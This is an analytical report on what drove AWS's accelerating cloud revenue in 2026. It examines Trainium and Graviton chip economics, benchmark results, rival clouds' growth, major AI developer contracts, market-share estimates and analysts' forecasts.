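AWS chief executive Matt Garman promised that Trainium4 would be ten times as fast as Trainium3 with 4-bit numbers, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026). Trainium3 handles 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, so its 4-bit speed is easy to beat. A year earlier, the targets were six times Trainium3's speed with 4-bit numbers and three times with 8-bit numbers, according to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*. The 8-bit figure in the table uses that older target, which Amazon may since have raised.

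Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic for inference. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory. A model with 50 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 50 gigabytes. Trainium2 can read it 58 times a second and Trainium3 98 times, which limits how fast either chip can write a single answer. Trainium4 could read it about 490 times. (Each read can serve many users at once, so total output is much higher.)

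The links between chips matter because the largest models don't fit on one chip. In Trainium2 servers, each chip passes data to its neighbors in a grid. Trainium3 servers have switches that connect every chip to every other, a change SemiAnalysis attributes to mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token to a few specialized parts of the model, which may be on distant chips. Trainium4 is to extend the linked group to as many as 1,152 chips, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026).

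A Trainium3 chip has half the memory of Nvidia's B300 and about 60% of its memory bandwidth. AWS makes up for this by using more chips, up to 144 per server, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent.

### More supply, lower prices or lower costs

An in-house chip can affect AWS's results in three ways. It may give AWS more accelerators than Nvidia alone would sell it, which adds revenue. It may let AWS charge customers less, which draws in more use but brings in less revenue per unit. Or it may reduce what AWS spends on the same computing, which raises profit but not revenue.

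Suppose AWS can get enough Nvidia GPUs to sell 100 million hours of computing in a quarter at $3 an hour. Suppose also that an Nvidia GB300 and a Trainium3 do the same work in an hour. The GB300 costs $2.31 an hour and the Trainium3 costs $1.05, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026).

| | Hours sold (million) | Revenue ($ million) | Cost ($ million) | Profit ($ million) |
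|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia only | 100 | 300 | 231 | 69 |
| More supply: 40 million Trainium hours on top | 140 | 420 | 273 | 147 |
| Lower cost: Trainium replaces 40 million Nvidia hours at the same price | 100 | 300 | 181 | 119 |
| Lower price: same replacement, Trainium at $2.10, no extra use | 100 | 264 | 181 | 83 |
| Lower price: same, but Trainium use rises by half | 120 | 306 | 202 | 104 |

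The price cut loses $36 million on hours that customers would have bought anyway. The extra use brings in $42 million, so revenue rises by only $6 million. With a 30% cut, use has to rise by 43% to keep revenue unchanged.

Lower prices can't increase usage unless AWS has spare machines, and it had few in 2026. A low price may still have persuaded a large developer to sign with AWS instead of a rival, but if Trainium raised third-quarter revenue, it more likely did so by adding supply.

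How much Trainium raised AWS's revenue depends on whether AWS was short of GPUs or power. If AWS had powered buildings but couldn't get enough Nvidia GPUs to fill them, nearly every Trainium chip added sales. If it was short of power, each Trainium chip used electricity that could have run a GPU. For example, if a Trainium chip used 0.8 kilowatts and rented for $1 an hour, while a GPU used 2 kilowatts and rented for $3, AWS would earn $1.25 per kilowatt-hour from Trainium and $1.50 from Nvidia. Trainium could still be more profitable in that case, even though it would bring in less revenue.

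According to MarketBeat's transcript, Jassy told investors in April that he expected running inference on Trainium instead of other companies' chips to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and add several percentage points to its operating margin. Three points of margin on third-quarter revenue would be about $1.4 billion of profit. Amazon could put the capital it saves into more data centers, which would raise revenue later.

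### How many chips, and how much revenue

Amazon announced that by February 2026, AWS had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips and Project Rainier had more than 500,000 of them in one cluster. Trainium3 started shipping at about the same time. Jassy's later figure of one accelerator every 14 seconds, or about 570,000 a quarter, includes chips from all manufacturers.

Two of Amazon's statements allow a rough estimate of Trainium's share. Garman said in December that AWS planned to deploy two million more Nvidia GPUs over two years, an average of 250,000 a quarter. Subtracting that from the October rate of 570,000 chips a quarter leaves about 320,000 Trainium chips, or 56% of the total. This combines a plan with an earlier rate, and GPU deliveries may well start slowly and speed up. But the estimate fits Jassy's statement in April that AWS was bringing in more Trainium chips than any other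 kind of AI chip.

Amazon has reported the revenue of its chip business as a series of round minimums:

- Over $10 billion a year in the fourth quarter of 2025, for Trainium and Graviton together
- Over $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026
- Over $25 billion in the second quarter, as Chen (2026), in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*, reported

The first two figures suggest that the business doubled in three months, but Jassy put growth in that quarter at nearly 40%. A run rate that reached $20 billion by growing 40% would have started at about $14.3 billion, well over the stated $10 billion. Amazon may also have widened what it counts. According to the Chinese translation of the call in 刘蕊's *亚马逊财报会* (2026), Jassy said only that growth remained in triple digits in the third quarter.

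If the chip business's annual run rate was still at least $25 billion and had at least doubled in a year, it rose by at least $12.5 billion. That is at least $3.1 billion a quarter, or 24% of AWS's $13.0 billion increase in quarterly revenue. If the run rate rose from $11 billion to $30 billion, which is a guess, the share would be 37%. Both percentages include some revenue that AWS would have earned anyway on processors from Nvidia, Intel or AMD.

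In April, Jassy also said the chip business would have a run rate of $50 billion if it stood alone. That figure assumes a business that sold the chips it made that year to AWS and other companies. A chipmaker might sell an accelerator for $25,000 and record all of it at once, while AWS might rent the same chip out for $1 an hour and record $8,760 a year for five or six years. The $50 billion is a way to compare Amazon with Nvidia, and AWS never received it as revenue.

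Customers' commitments have grown faster than revenue. In October, Jassy said that revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton had each risen more than 20-fold in a year. In April, he had put Trainium commitments at over $225 billion. If Trainium commitments were still near that level in September, they had been about $11 billion or less a year earlier.

Most of that 20-fold increase in commitments probably came from two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion and OpenAI's $100 billion add up to $210 billion, although Anthropic can spend some of its commitment on things other than Trainium. As of September, most of the revenue from these contracts had yet to come in.

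### The $2 billion that customers saved

Jassy said that customers using Amazon's chips had saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter. In his remarks in 刘蕊's article, he doesn't say what the saving is measured against. The natural comparison is what the same work would have cost on other companies' chips.

Amazon's other claims lead to about the same number. It says Graviton's price-performance, the amount of work a customer gets for a dollar, is 30% to 40% better than competitors', and Jassy said Trainium2's is about 30% better than that of comparable GPUs. A customer who spends $100 on a chip that is 30% better saves $30, because the same work would have cost $130 elsewhere. The chip business had an annual run rate of at least $25 billion, or $6.25 billion a quarter, so savings of 30% to 40% would be $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion a quarter.

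Amazon may therefore have calculated the $2 billion by multiplying its chip revenue by its own estimate of the chips' price-performance advantage. If so, the figure is not independent evidence that the chips save money.

None of the saving is AWS revenue either. In the example, AWS records the $100 the customer paid, not the $30 saved. If every customer would otherwise have rented other chips from AWS at the higher price, Amazon's chips lowered AWS's third-quarter revenue by $2 billion. That assumption is extreme, because some customers would have bought less or gone elsewhere, and some spent their savings on more computing. But the more each customer saves, the more extra use AWS needs to make up for the lost revenue.

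### Why AI developers need Graviton

Graviton isn't an AI accelerator, but it benefits from AI because AI agents run programs, and CPUs such as Graviton are built for that work. Trainium's grid is fast when it can do the same operation on many numbers, but each step of a program can depend on the result of the last. If a test fails, for instance, the agent opens a file, changes a line and runs the test again.

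In reinforcement learning, expensive accelerators sit idle if there are too few CPUs to check their output, so a developer has good reason to rent more CPUs than it needs on average. Agents in everyday use also need CPUs, since each one usually runs in an isolated environment with its own cores.

If 1,000 coding agents each used four CPU cores at one cent per core per hour, and all shared 50 accelerators at $1.50 an hour each, the CPUs would cost $40 an hour and the accelerators $75. Graviton would account for about a third of the bill. If the agents mostly wrote text, Graviton's share would be close to zero.

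Existing customers also seem to be using more Graviton. In February, Amazon said that over 90% of its top 1,000 customers used the chip, and in April Jassy said that 98% of EC2's top 1,000 customers did. Very few large customers were not already using it, so the 20-fold rise in commitments must have come mainly from heavier use, such as Meta's agreement for tens of millions of cores. Jassy also said that the backlog for the previous generation of Graviton had doubled in a quarter, even though a newer one was on sale, which suggests that customers were short of CPUs of any kind.

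Most ordinary software also runs on Intel and AMD processors, which AWS rents out too. Without Graviton, AWS would probably have kept much of this revenue, provided it could get enough of those processors.

### Outside tests and the software problem

The best outside evidence on cost comes from AgentX, a SemiAnalysis test that replays recorded sessions of people using a coding agent. The first set had 393 sessions, and a typical request contained about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*).

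Trainium3 did up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as the GB300. Nearly all of that advantage comes from its lower cost, since the GB300's $2.31 is 2.2 times Trainium3's $1.05. The remaining 4% matches the lead EconoTimes reported for Trainium3 in the test. The GB300 has much faster memory, so Trainium3 must have used its hardware more fully to roughly match the GB300's performance. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 reaches its top memory speed even when moving small pieces of data, which Nvidia's GPUs don't.

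The GB300 answered sooner than Trainium3. At the settings where the chips did the most work, one request in ten waited at least 4.5 seconds for its first token on Trainium3, and at least 1.8 seconds on the GB300. Trainium3's lower computing speed probably explains the longer wait, because a model has to process new input before it writes anything, and that takes a lot of arithmetic. The delay matters much more for a programmer waiting at a screen than for an agent working overnight.

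Amazon submitted the Trainium3 results itself, and they were still a preview. Engineers from Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design group, also helped validate the more detailed hardware tests. Amazon's involvement is a reason to treat the result with some caution, but not to dismiss it, because manufacturers often help tune their chips for such tests and SemiAnalysis publishes its test code. The test also covers only one model and one kind of work.

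Chen and colleagues found that Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system beat Trainium3. AWS began renting out that system in December 2026, too late to affect the third quarter.

The result supports Amazon's claim that Trainium is cheap to run, but it doesn't show how much customers save. SemiAnalysis compared the cost of owning and operating the chips, while Amazon's price-performance claims concern what customers pay. AWS could keep most of the savings as profit. Amazon does cite customers who say they benefited. It says Anthropic and several smaller companies are cutting costs by up to 50% with Trainium, and the video company Decart is getting faster results at half the cost of GPUs. Amazon chose these customers, and "up to 50%" describes the best case.

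The usual objection to Trainium has been its software. Most AI researchers write their programs in PyTorch, a toolkit that works smoothly with Nvidia's software, CUDA. To use Trainium, they had to go through an extra layer that recorded operations in batches before running them and didn't support PyTorch's standard methods for splitting work across chips. Chen and Patel (2026) report in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that researchers had to relearn how to write a training program.

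AWS says existing PyTorch code now runs on its Trainium3 servers without changes. That is its aim, and it is true of many programs but not yet all. TorchNeuron lets PyTorch run on Trainium directly. In principle, a user only has to replace "cuda" with "neuron" in the code, and most of the rest should work. Chen and Patel tried it for a couple of weeks and liked it, but they ran into bugs and judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity" of CUDA.

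Amazon made TorchNeuron open source only around the time of the October results, so easier software can't explain much of the growth up to September. Until then, Trainium's customers were mainly AI developers such as Anthropic, whose engineers could program the chip at a low level, and companies using Bedrock, which didn't need to program it because AWS runs the models for them. Trainium already handled most of Bedrock's inference. It has barely reached ordinary companies that train their own models.

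### Manufacturing limits and sales outside AWS

Amazon designs its own chips but still faces the shortages that affect Nvidia. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures both Trainium and Nvidia's chips. On the October call, Jassy said that Amazon's allocation of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, limited how many chips it could supply. Both companies also need the same scarce high-speed memory. Trainium gives AWS a useful second claim on these supplies, but AWS still can't order as many chips as customers want.

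Amazon still plans to sell some of its Trainium chips to other companies. Jassy first raised the possibility in July, and in October he said sales would begin in late 2027. He called it a multibillion-dollar business, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Amazon is already testing Trainium in data centers it doesn't run, and it intends to sell complete systems rather than individual chips, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers* (2026).

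*The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) argues that Amazon has a good opening to sell its chips, because rival chipmakers' markups are so large that it could undercut them and still make money. The argument against selling is that AWS can rent a chip out for years. Jassy described the choice as one between quick cash from a sale and longer-lasting income from renting, and said Amazon would review the split every year.

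Selling chips makes more sense than renting them out when power is scarcer than wafers, because a buyer with its own electricity supply can run chips that AWS would have had to leave in a warehouse. If wafers are the limit, each chip Amazon sells is one AWS can't rent out. A decision to sell while AWS is turning customers away suggests that Amazon expects to be shorter of power than of chips by late 2027, or that it wants to win customers who would never move to AWS.

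Chip sales to outside buyers added nothing to AWS's results in the third quarter of 2026, and they may never count toward its growth. Xie and colleagues report that Annapurna has kept its own profit-and-loss accounts outside AWS since a reorganization in December 2025. Amazon could therefore report these sales in another segment, in which case diverting chips from AWS to outside buyers would reduce AWS's revenue.

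## Rivals, market trackers and buyer surveys: what was particular to AWS

Google, like AWS, designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and its cloud business grew 103% in the third quarter of 2026, against 39% at AWS. Rivals' results are a rough test of the explanations for AWS's growth. If every large cloud company sped up at the same time, the cause was probably something they share, such as demand for AI, and only growth beyond that needs a cause particular to AWS.

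| Company | Revenue, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | A year earlier ($ billion) | Added ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.0 | 33.0 | 13.0 | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.2 | 22.4 | 10.8 | 48% |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 15.2 | 15.5 | 103% |
| Oracle, all cloud services | 11.6 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 62% |
| Alibaba Cloud, outside customers | 7.1 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 45% |

The Azure figures match those in Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), and the other rivals' figures come from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Oracle's quarter ended a month earlier than the others'.

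AWS grew the slowest of the five. Herrera attributed its slower growth to Amazon having pioneered the business, which left it with a larger base. The $13.0 billion AWS added would have been 86% growth at Google Cloud. But Google added even more, so AWS's size can't explain the whole gap.

Neoclouds also grew quickly, but from a much smaller base. Synergy Research Group, which estimates cloud companies' market shares, put CoreWeave's share at 2% in the third quarter. Allowing for rounding, that means revenue of between $2.5 billion and $4.2 billion. A year earlier, CoreWeave's quarterly revenue was "well over a billion dollars", according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*.

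### When each company sped up

| Year-over-year growth | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 20% | 24% | 28% | 37% | 39% |
| Azure | about 40% | 39% | 40% | 42% | 48% |
| Google Cloud | 34% | 50% | 63% | 82% | 103% |
| Whole market | 25% | 29% | 35% | 43% | 55% |

Omdia, another research firm, estimated the two rivals' fourth-quarter rates and the first two market rates. Its rates for Google can differ slightly from Google's own. The later market rates come from Synergy.

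Stocktwits' *Alphabet Crushes Q3* reported that Google Cloud's growth rose from 32% to 34% in the third quarter of 2025. AWS's growth began to rise noticeably in the same quarter. Azure's growth stayed near 40% until mid-2026 and then jumped. The market's growth rate had been rising since late 2023, well before AWS's noticeable rise began.

Quarter-on-quarter growth is more revealing because AWS's accounts show that growth jumped in spring 2026, which could have been due to its customers or a large new site.

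| Quarter-on-quarter growth | Average of the two quarters to March 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 6.7% | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| Azure | about 8% | about 13% | 12.7% |
| Google Cloud | about 15% | 24% | 24% |

The first two Azure figures are estimates. Microsoft's Azure revenue was $101.9 billion in the year to June, including about $22.4 billion in the first quarter and $29.4 billion in the last. That leaves $50.1 billion for the two quarters in between. If Azure grew at the same rate in both, that rate was about 8%, and growth then rose to 13% in the spring.

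Growth therefore sped up at all three companies in the same quarter. More demand from customers could have caused that, and so could larger deliveries of Nvidia's chips, which all three rent out. A new AWS building can't have caused it, though it may have helped AWS keep up.

In the summer, however, AWS slowed while Azure and Google Cloud roughly kept up their spring pace. Azure added $3.75 billion between the second and third quarters, the same as AWS, although Azure is more than a quarter smaller. Weaker demand for cloud computing is an unlikely cause, since rivals were selling so much of it. Late deliveries of capacity would explain the slowdown better, as would a large contract that had produced most of its increase in the spring.

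### What each company counts as cloud

Until September 2026, Microsoft published Azure's growth rate but not its revenue (The Star, *Microsoft reveals Azure cloud sales in reporting shift*, 2026), so outsiders had to estimate how many dollars each percentage point was worth. Microsoft now publishes the revenue every quarter. It also narrowed its definition of Azure (The Next Web, 2026), so the 48% growth in the third quarter isn't strictly comparable with the 40% it reported in the spring. Microsoft restated two years of figures under the new definition, so the comparison with a year earlier is sound. It still doesn't disclose Azure's profit or how much of Azure's revenue comes from OpenAI (eWeek, *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed*, 2026).

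Oracle's total includes business applications such as accounting software, and Google Cloud's includes Google's office software. AWS sells relatively little of either. If these applications grow more slowly than rented computing, the totals understate how fast the comparable parts of Oracle and Google grew.

Sales of Google's chips have the opposite effect. Google used to rent out TPUs only in its own cloud, but it now also sells complete TPU systems for customers' data centers. Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'*). Unlike rent, a sale can count as revenue all at once. Google gave no figure for these sales, though Kurian said growth without them was still very strong.

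Synergy's estimates allow a rough check on how much TPU systems added to Google's growth. The firm counts rented computing, the databases and tools that run on it, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer. A TPU system in a customer's own building should fall outside that definition. Synergy gave Google 16% of a $168 billion market, which is between $26.0 billion and $27.7 billion allowing for rounding, while Google reported $30.7 billion. The difference is $3.0 billion to $4.7 billion, up from $0.6 billion to $1.7 billion a year earlier. If TPU systems account for all of that rise, they brought in between $1.3 billion and $4.1 billion, and the rest of Google Cloud grew between 75% and 94%. This estimate fails if Synergy does count the systems as cloud services. Even so, they would have to account for nearly two-thirds of Google's increase for the rest of its cloud business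 to have grown only 39%, the same rate as AWS.

### The same few customers

Anthropic and OpenAI each buy computing from several companies, so part of the large clouds' shared growth comes from these two customers rather than from a general rise in demand.

Anthropic has promised Google even more than it has promised Amazon. Sean lists the minimums in its amended prospectus:

| Supplier | Minimum ($ billion) | Period | Average per quarter ($ billion) |
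|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 4.1 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 2.75 |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | 1.7 |

Google's figure excludes additional TPU computing for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic estimates at $125 billion to $150 billion. The Microsoft commitment starts in November, so it contributed nothing to Azure's third quarter. Anthropic can cancel any part of the commitment that Microsoft fails to deliver.

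Anthropic's computing costs rose by about $7.7 billion in the year to the third quarter, counting all its suppliers. That is about 13% of the $60 billion by which the cloud market grew. It is an extraordinary share for one customer, but it leaves most of the growth to others. At Google, even if every dollar that Anthropic spent outside its short-term deals had gone there, and all of it had been new, it would explain less than a third of the increase. (Any TPU systems that Anthropic bought outright would come on top.)

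OpenAI has probably mattered more to Azure than Anthropic has to AWS. Analysts at the investment bank Stifel estimated that OpenAI supplied about half of Azure's revenue growth in the year to June 2026, according to Techzine's *Microsoft will start disclosing Azure revenue*. Azure grew 41% that year, so its other customers would have contributed about 20 percentage points.

Anthropic and OpenAI most likely added about $3.5 billion to AWS's third-quarter revenue, which leaves roughly 29 points of growth from other customers. Even on the highest estimates for those two, other customers contributed about 20 points. So AWS may have grown at least as fast as Azure among ordinary customers, although Azure grew faster overall. The two estimates cover different periods, and neither company has confirmed its part.

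OpenAI's move to other suppliers also helped AWS, which may have won some spending that would otherwise have gone to Microsoft. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, CIO Dive reported. Within days, AWS announced its first large OpenAI contract.

### AWS's share of the market

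Synergy put worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure services at $168 billion in the third quarter, up 55% from $108 billion. AWS grew 39%, more slowly than the market, so its share fell from 29% to 26%. Microsoft's share fell from 20% to 19%, while Google's rose from 13% to 16%.

According to TechInsights' *Cloud Infrastructure Services*, the firm tracks more than 120 providers and makes its quarterly estimates once most of the large ones have reported. It has to judge which parts of each company's revenue fit its definition and exclude the rest. AWS's 26% share works out to about $43.7 billion, a little less than the $46.0 billion Amazon reported.

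Omdia defines the market differently from Synergy and gets a smaller total. Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 29% in Q4 2025* put spending in the fourth quarter of 2025 at $110.9 billion, compared with Synergy's $119 billion. TechRadar's *Cloud spending soars as hyperscalers up AI investment* gave Omdia's shares for that quarter as 32% for AWS, 22% for Azure and 12% for Google. AWS's 32% of Omdia's total is almost exactly its full reported revenue. Reading the gap between Omdia's 32% and Synergy's 26% as a decline would therefore greatly exaggerate AWS's loss of share, because most of the six points may come from the difference in method.

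Newcomers may also explain part of the fall in AWS's market share in Synergy's figures. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's xAI earlier in 2026, entered the top ten for the first time with 3% of the market, and Anthropic entered with 2%. Without those two, AWS's share would have been about 27.4%, so they account for nearly half of its three-point fall.

Anthropic and its cloud suppliers can both record revenue from the same Claude sale, so Synergy's market total includes some money twice unless Synergy removes the overlap. SpaceX's 3% share is about $5 billion, and Anthropic spent roughly that much on short-term computing in the quarter, some of it with xAI. Anthropic, which Synergy also counts as a provider, may therefore have supplied much of the revenue behind SpaceX's share.

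### Separating common growth from AWS's own

If AWS had grown at the same rate as other providers, it would have added more than the $13.0 billion it did.

| Comparison | Growth | What AWS would have added at that rate ($ billion) | AWS's shortfall ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 48% | 15.8 | about 3 |
| All other providers, without SpaceX and Anthropic | about 51% | 16.8 | about 4 |
| All other providers | about 62% | 20.5 | about 7.5 |

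None of these comparisons shows extra growth that would need an explanation particular to AWS. Trainium, Jassy's flywheel and AWS's new data centers may all have added revenue, but together they didn't lift its growth above its competitors'. Something also held AWS back, probably its large business in ordinary computing, since storage and databases are unlikely to double in a year. A shortage of capacity may also have slowed it.

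AWS's own contribution looks larger in a comparison of how much growth rates changed. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, AWS's rate rose by 19 percentage points and Azure's by about eight. If AWS's rate would have risen by the same eight points anyway, the other 11 came from factors particular to AWS. On year-earlier revenue of $33.0 billion, those 11 points were worth about $3.7 billion.

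That is close to the $3.5 billion or so that Anthropic and OpenAI probably added. The match may be a coincidence, but a plausible explanation is that Azure already had a very large AI developer as a customer in 2025 and AWS was catching up. But the result depends heavily on the choice of rival. Google's growth rate rose by 69 points, and the market's by about 30. Compared with either, AWS again has no extra growth to explain.

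Rivals are also an imperfect comparison group because AWS affects their growth. If AWS runs out of machines and a customer goes to Google instead, AWS's growth falls and Google's rises. The shortfalls in the table would then partly reflect business that AWS turned away rather than weaker demand for its services.

Demand alone may not explain the shared acceleration, because the large clouds were all expanding supply. Microsoft opened 24 data centers in the quarter and still received some rented capacity late, according to its *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said Azure beat expectations partly because engineers had freed up GPUs and found underused CPUs to rent out. Customers were evidently waiting for both kinds of processor, as Jassy described at AWS.

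Kurian's account of Google's growth also resembles Jassy's flywheel. He said customers who build agents go on to buy computing, storage and databases. If he is right, the flywheel helps explain why core services grew across the industry, but not why a customer would choose AWS.

Jassy's claim of a structural cost advantage is weaker against Google than against companies that rent from neoclouds. *雲端營收翻倍 Google仍燒91億現金* (黃, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's operating margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2% in a year. AWS's rose from 34.6% to 38.6%, so its lead shrank from 11 percentage points to about two, although the two businesses sell different mixes of products. Google Cloud was also growing faster.

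### How far demand spread beyond AI developers

Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) reports that sales of cloud services specific to generative AI rose 165% in the year to the second quarter, while the whole market grew 43%. If all other services grew 24%, about the rate that AWS's core services may have reached, generative AI accounted for around half of the market's growth; if they grew 30%, it accounted for a little over a third. These shares are close to the range for AWS, so AWS's mix of AI and core growth doesn't look unusual.

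AWS's two main rivals also described growth across many kinds of customer. Microsoft said Azure's growth came from large, medium and small businesses, and from core services as well as AI. Foundry, Microsoft's counterpart to Bedrock, had more than 120,000 customers, and its revenue had more than tripled in a year. Kurian said existing customers of Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for companies, had more than quadrupled their spending on it.

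Spending can be concentrated among a few customers even when there are many. Kurian said more than 2,600 customers had each used at least 100 billion tokens in 12 months, and around 75 of them had used at least 10 trillion. If each customer used only the minimum for its group, the 75 largest, about 3% of these customers, used three-quarters of the tokens.

Surveys of corporate technology buyers have the same weakness. They typically ask whether a company expects to spend more on cloud services or AI next year, and report the percentage that says yes. That can show how widespread interest is, but it gives a small manufacturer the same weight as a bank, and AI developers barely affect the result. Suppose 800 out of 1,000 companies each spend an extra $100,000 on cloud services in a quarter. A survey would find that 80% had raised their spending, yet the total would be $80 million, about 3%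 of the $2.75 billion that Anthropic alone probably added at AWS. Budgets can also rise because prices do, and suppliers that sponsor surveys have an interest in finding strong demand. Dollar amounts weighted by company size would be more useful, especially if buyers reported actual rather than planned spending.

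## Forecasts: what was predicted and whether growth above 40% can last

In the summer of 2025, AWS was growing 17.5% a year and losing market share. A few analysts predicted that its growth would speed up and said why. Their forecasts are a useful test of the explanations because the analysts made them before they knew the result.

Most of these forecasts were for the whole of 2026, which isn't over. AWS took in $125.8 billion in the first nine months. If it takes in about $50 billion in the fourth quarter, 40% more than a year earlier, its revenue for 2026 will be about $176 billion, 37% more than in 2025.

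### Forecasts that named a cause

Morgan Stanley analysts used capital spending and expected data-center floor space to estimate that AWS could grow 20% or more in 2026, according to *AWS growth has the potential to accelerate to 20%+ in ’26* (2025). Growth of 37% is consistent with that forecast, which had no upper limit. But floor space is a poor guide to revenue when AWS is filling it with accelerators, which earn far more per square foot than ordinary servers. Sherwood News reported that the bank listed "yield per foot" among its caveats.

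In early September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) predicted in *Amazon's AI Resurgence* that AWS's growth would exceed 20% by the end of the year. They had tracked three AWS sites in the final stages of construction, with more than 1.3 gigawatts of capacity to train Anthropic's models, and expected growth to rise once the sites opened.

AWS grew 24% in the fourth quarter, so the prediction was right. The evidence that the campuses caused the growth is weaker. AWS had already grown 20.2% in the third quarter, and in early September the same analysts thought the campuses were not yet earning meaningful revenue. AWS revenue then rose by $2.6 billion in the fourth quarter, while Anthropic's computing costs across all its suppliers probably rose by about $0.6 billion. The campuses opened at the right time and probably helped, but most of the increase must have come from other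 customers.

Wells Fargo's forecast also relied on Anthropic. The bank forecast that AWS would grow 22% in 2026, according to TipRanks' *5-Star Analyst Upgrades Amazon Stock Forecast*. *Amazon raised at Wells Fargo; Sees Anthropic-driven AWS boost* reported that the bank expected Anthropic to contribute seven percentage points and Project Rainier five.

Wells Fargo's forecast that Anthropic would add seven points to AWS's growth in 2026 may turn out about right. If AWS received 55% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of the year and earns about $4 billion from the company in each of the last two quarters, its revenue from Anthropic will rise from roughly $4 billion in 2025 to about $13 billion in 2026. That increase would add seven points to AWS's growth, though the true figure could be several points higher or lower. But the forecast left only 15 points for all other customers,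 who are on course to contribute about 30.

Justin Post of BofA Securities based his forecast on AWS's capacity in gigawatts. *Is Amazon Underestimated?* (Lahiri, 2026) reported in February that Post estimated AWS had about 15 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2025 and would have more than 31 by the end of 2027. His 2025 figure is higher than the rough estimate of 11.6 gigawatts used earlier, and Amazon has published neither. He assumed that each added gigawatt would bring in $5.4 billion of revenue, which matches 2025, when AWS added 3.9 gigawatts and its revenue rose by about $21 billion.

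His figures fit together as follows:

1. AWS added 1.2 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025, which took it to 16.2.
2. Post's forecast of $164 billion for 2026 was $35 billion more than AWS earned in 2025. At $5.4 billion each, that takes 6.5 new gigawatts.
3. His $209 billion for 2027 was another $45 billion, or 8.3 gigawatts, which brings the total to 31.

AWS's 2026 revenue is likely to exceed Post's forecast of $164 billion by about $12 billion. To reach his forecast at a steady pace, AWS had to grow a little under 6% a quarter. It grew 5.6% in the first quarter, close to that pace, and then 12.4% in the second. AWS therefore either opened capacity faster than Post expected that spring or earned more from each gigawatt. At his ratio of revenue to capacity, a $47 billion increase in revenue would take 8.7 gigawatts of new capacity in one year. If AWS adds only 6.5, each new gigawatt will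 have brought in about $7.2 billion.

| Forecaster | Date | Basis | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | August 2025 | Floor space | 20% or more in 2026 | About 37% |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | Trainium campuses for Anthropic | Above 20% by end of 2025 | 24% in Q4 2025 |
| Wells Fargo | September 2025 | Project Rainier and Anthropic | 22% in 2026 | About 37% |
| BofA Securities | February 2026 | Revenue per gigawatt | 27% in 2026 | About 37% |

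All four forecasters expected new capacity to speed up growth, and it did. But none of them predicted growth near 37%, even with Anthropic's demand included. They most likely left out demand from other customers, including OpenAI and the companies buying more core services.

Other analysts were closer. Creative Strategies' *The AWS Acceleration Thesis* found forecasts for 2026 ranging from 19% to 38%, with several in the mid-30s. Its own baseline was 27%, but it considered growth of around 40% possible in 2027 if Amazon kept spending at the same intensity.

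By October, the analysts' consensus was that AWS would grow 38% in the third quarter. Its revenue beat the consensus by 1.3%, 鲍 reported, which implies that analysts had expected about $45.4 billion. A forecast made that late is little evidence of what caused the growth, because analysts already had Amazon's second-quarter results.

### The arithmetic of 40% and $1 trillion

Jassy expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and to become a business with $1 trillion of revenue within five to ten years. Starting from the estimate for 2026, growth of exactly 40% would give these figures:

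| Year | Growth | Revenue ($ billion) | Added in the year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 129 | 21 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 37% | 176 | 47 |
| 2027 | 40% | 246 | 70 |
| 2028 | 40% | 345 | 99 |

AWS would have to grow about 43% a year for three more years to go from $345 billion to $1 trillion by 2031. It would add around $300 billion in 2031, more than twice its 2025 revenue. Reaching $1 trillion by 2036 would require only 14% a year for eight years, so Jassy's forecast could still come true if growth dropped by almost two-thirds in 2029.

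He may have meant the annualized run rate, which reaches any target sooner. From $184 billion, the run rate would have to grow about 40% a year to reach $1 trillion in five years, or 18% a year to reach it in ten. Reaching it in five would require the growth Jassy has projected for 2027 and 2028 to continue for three more years.

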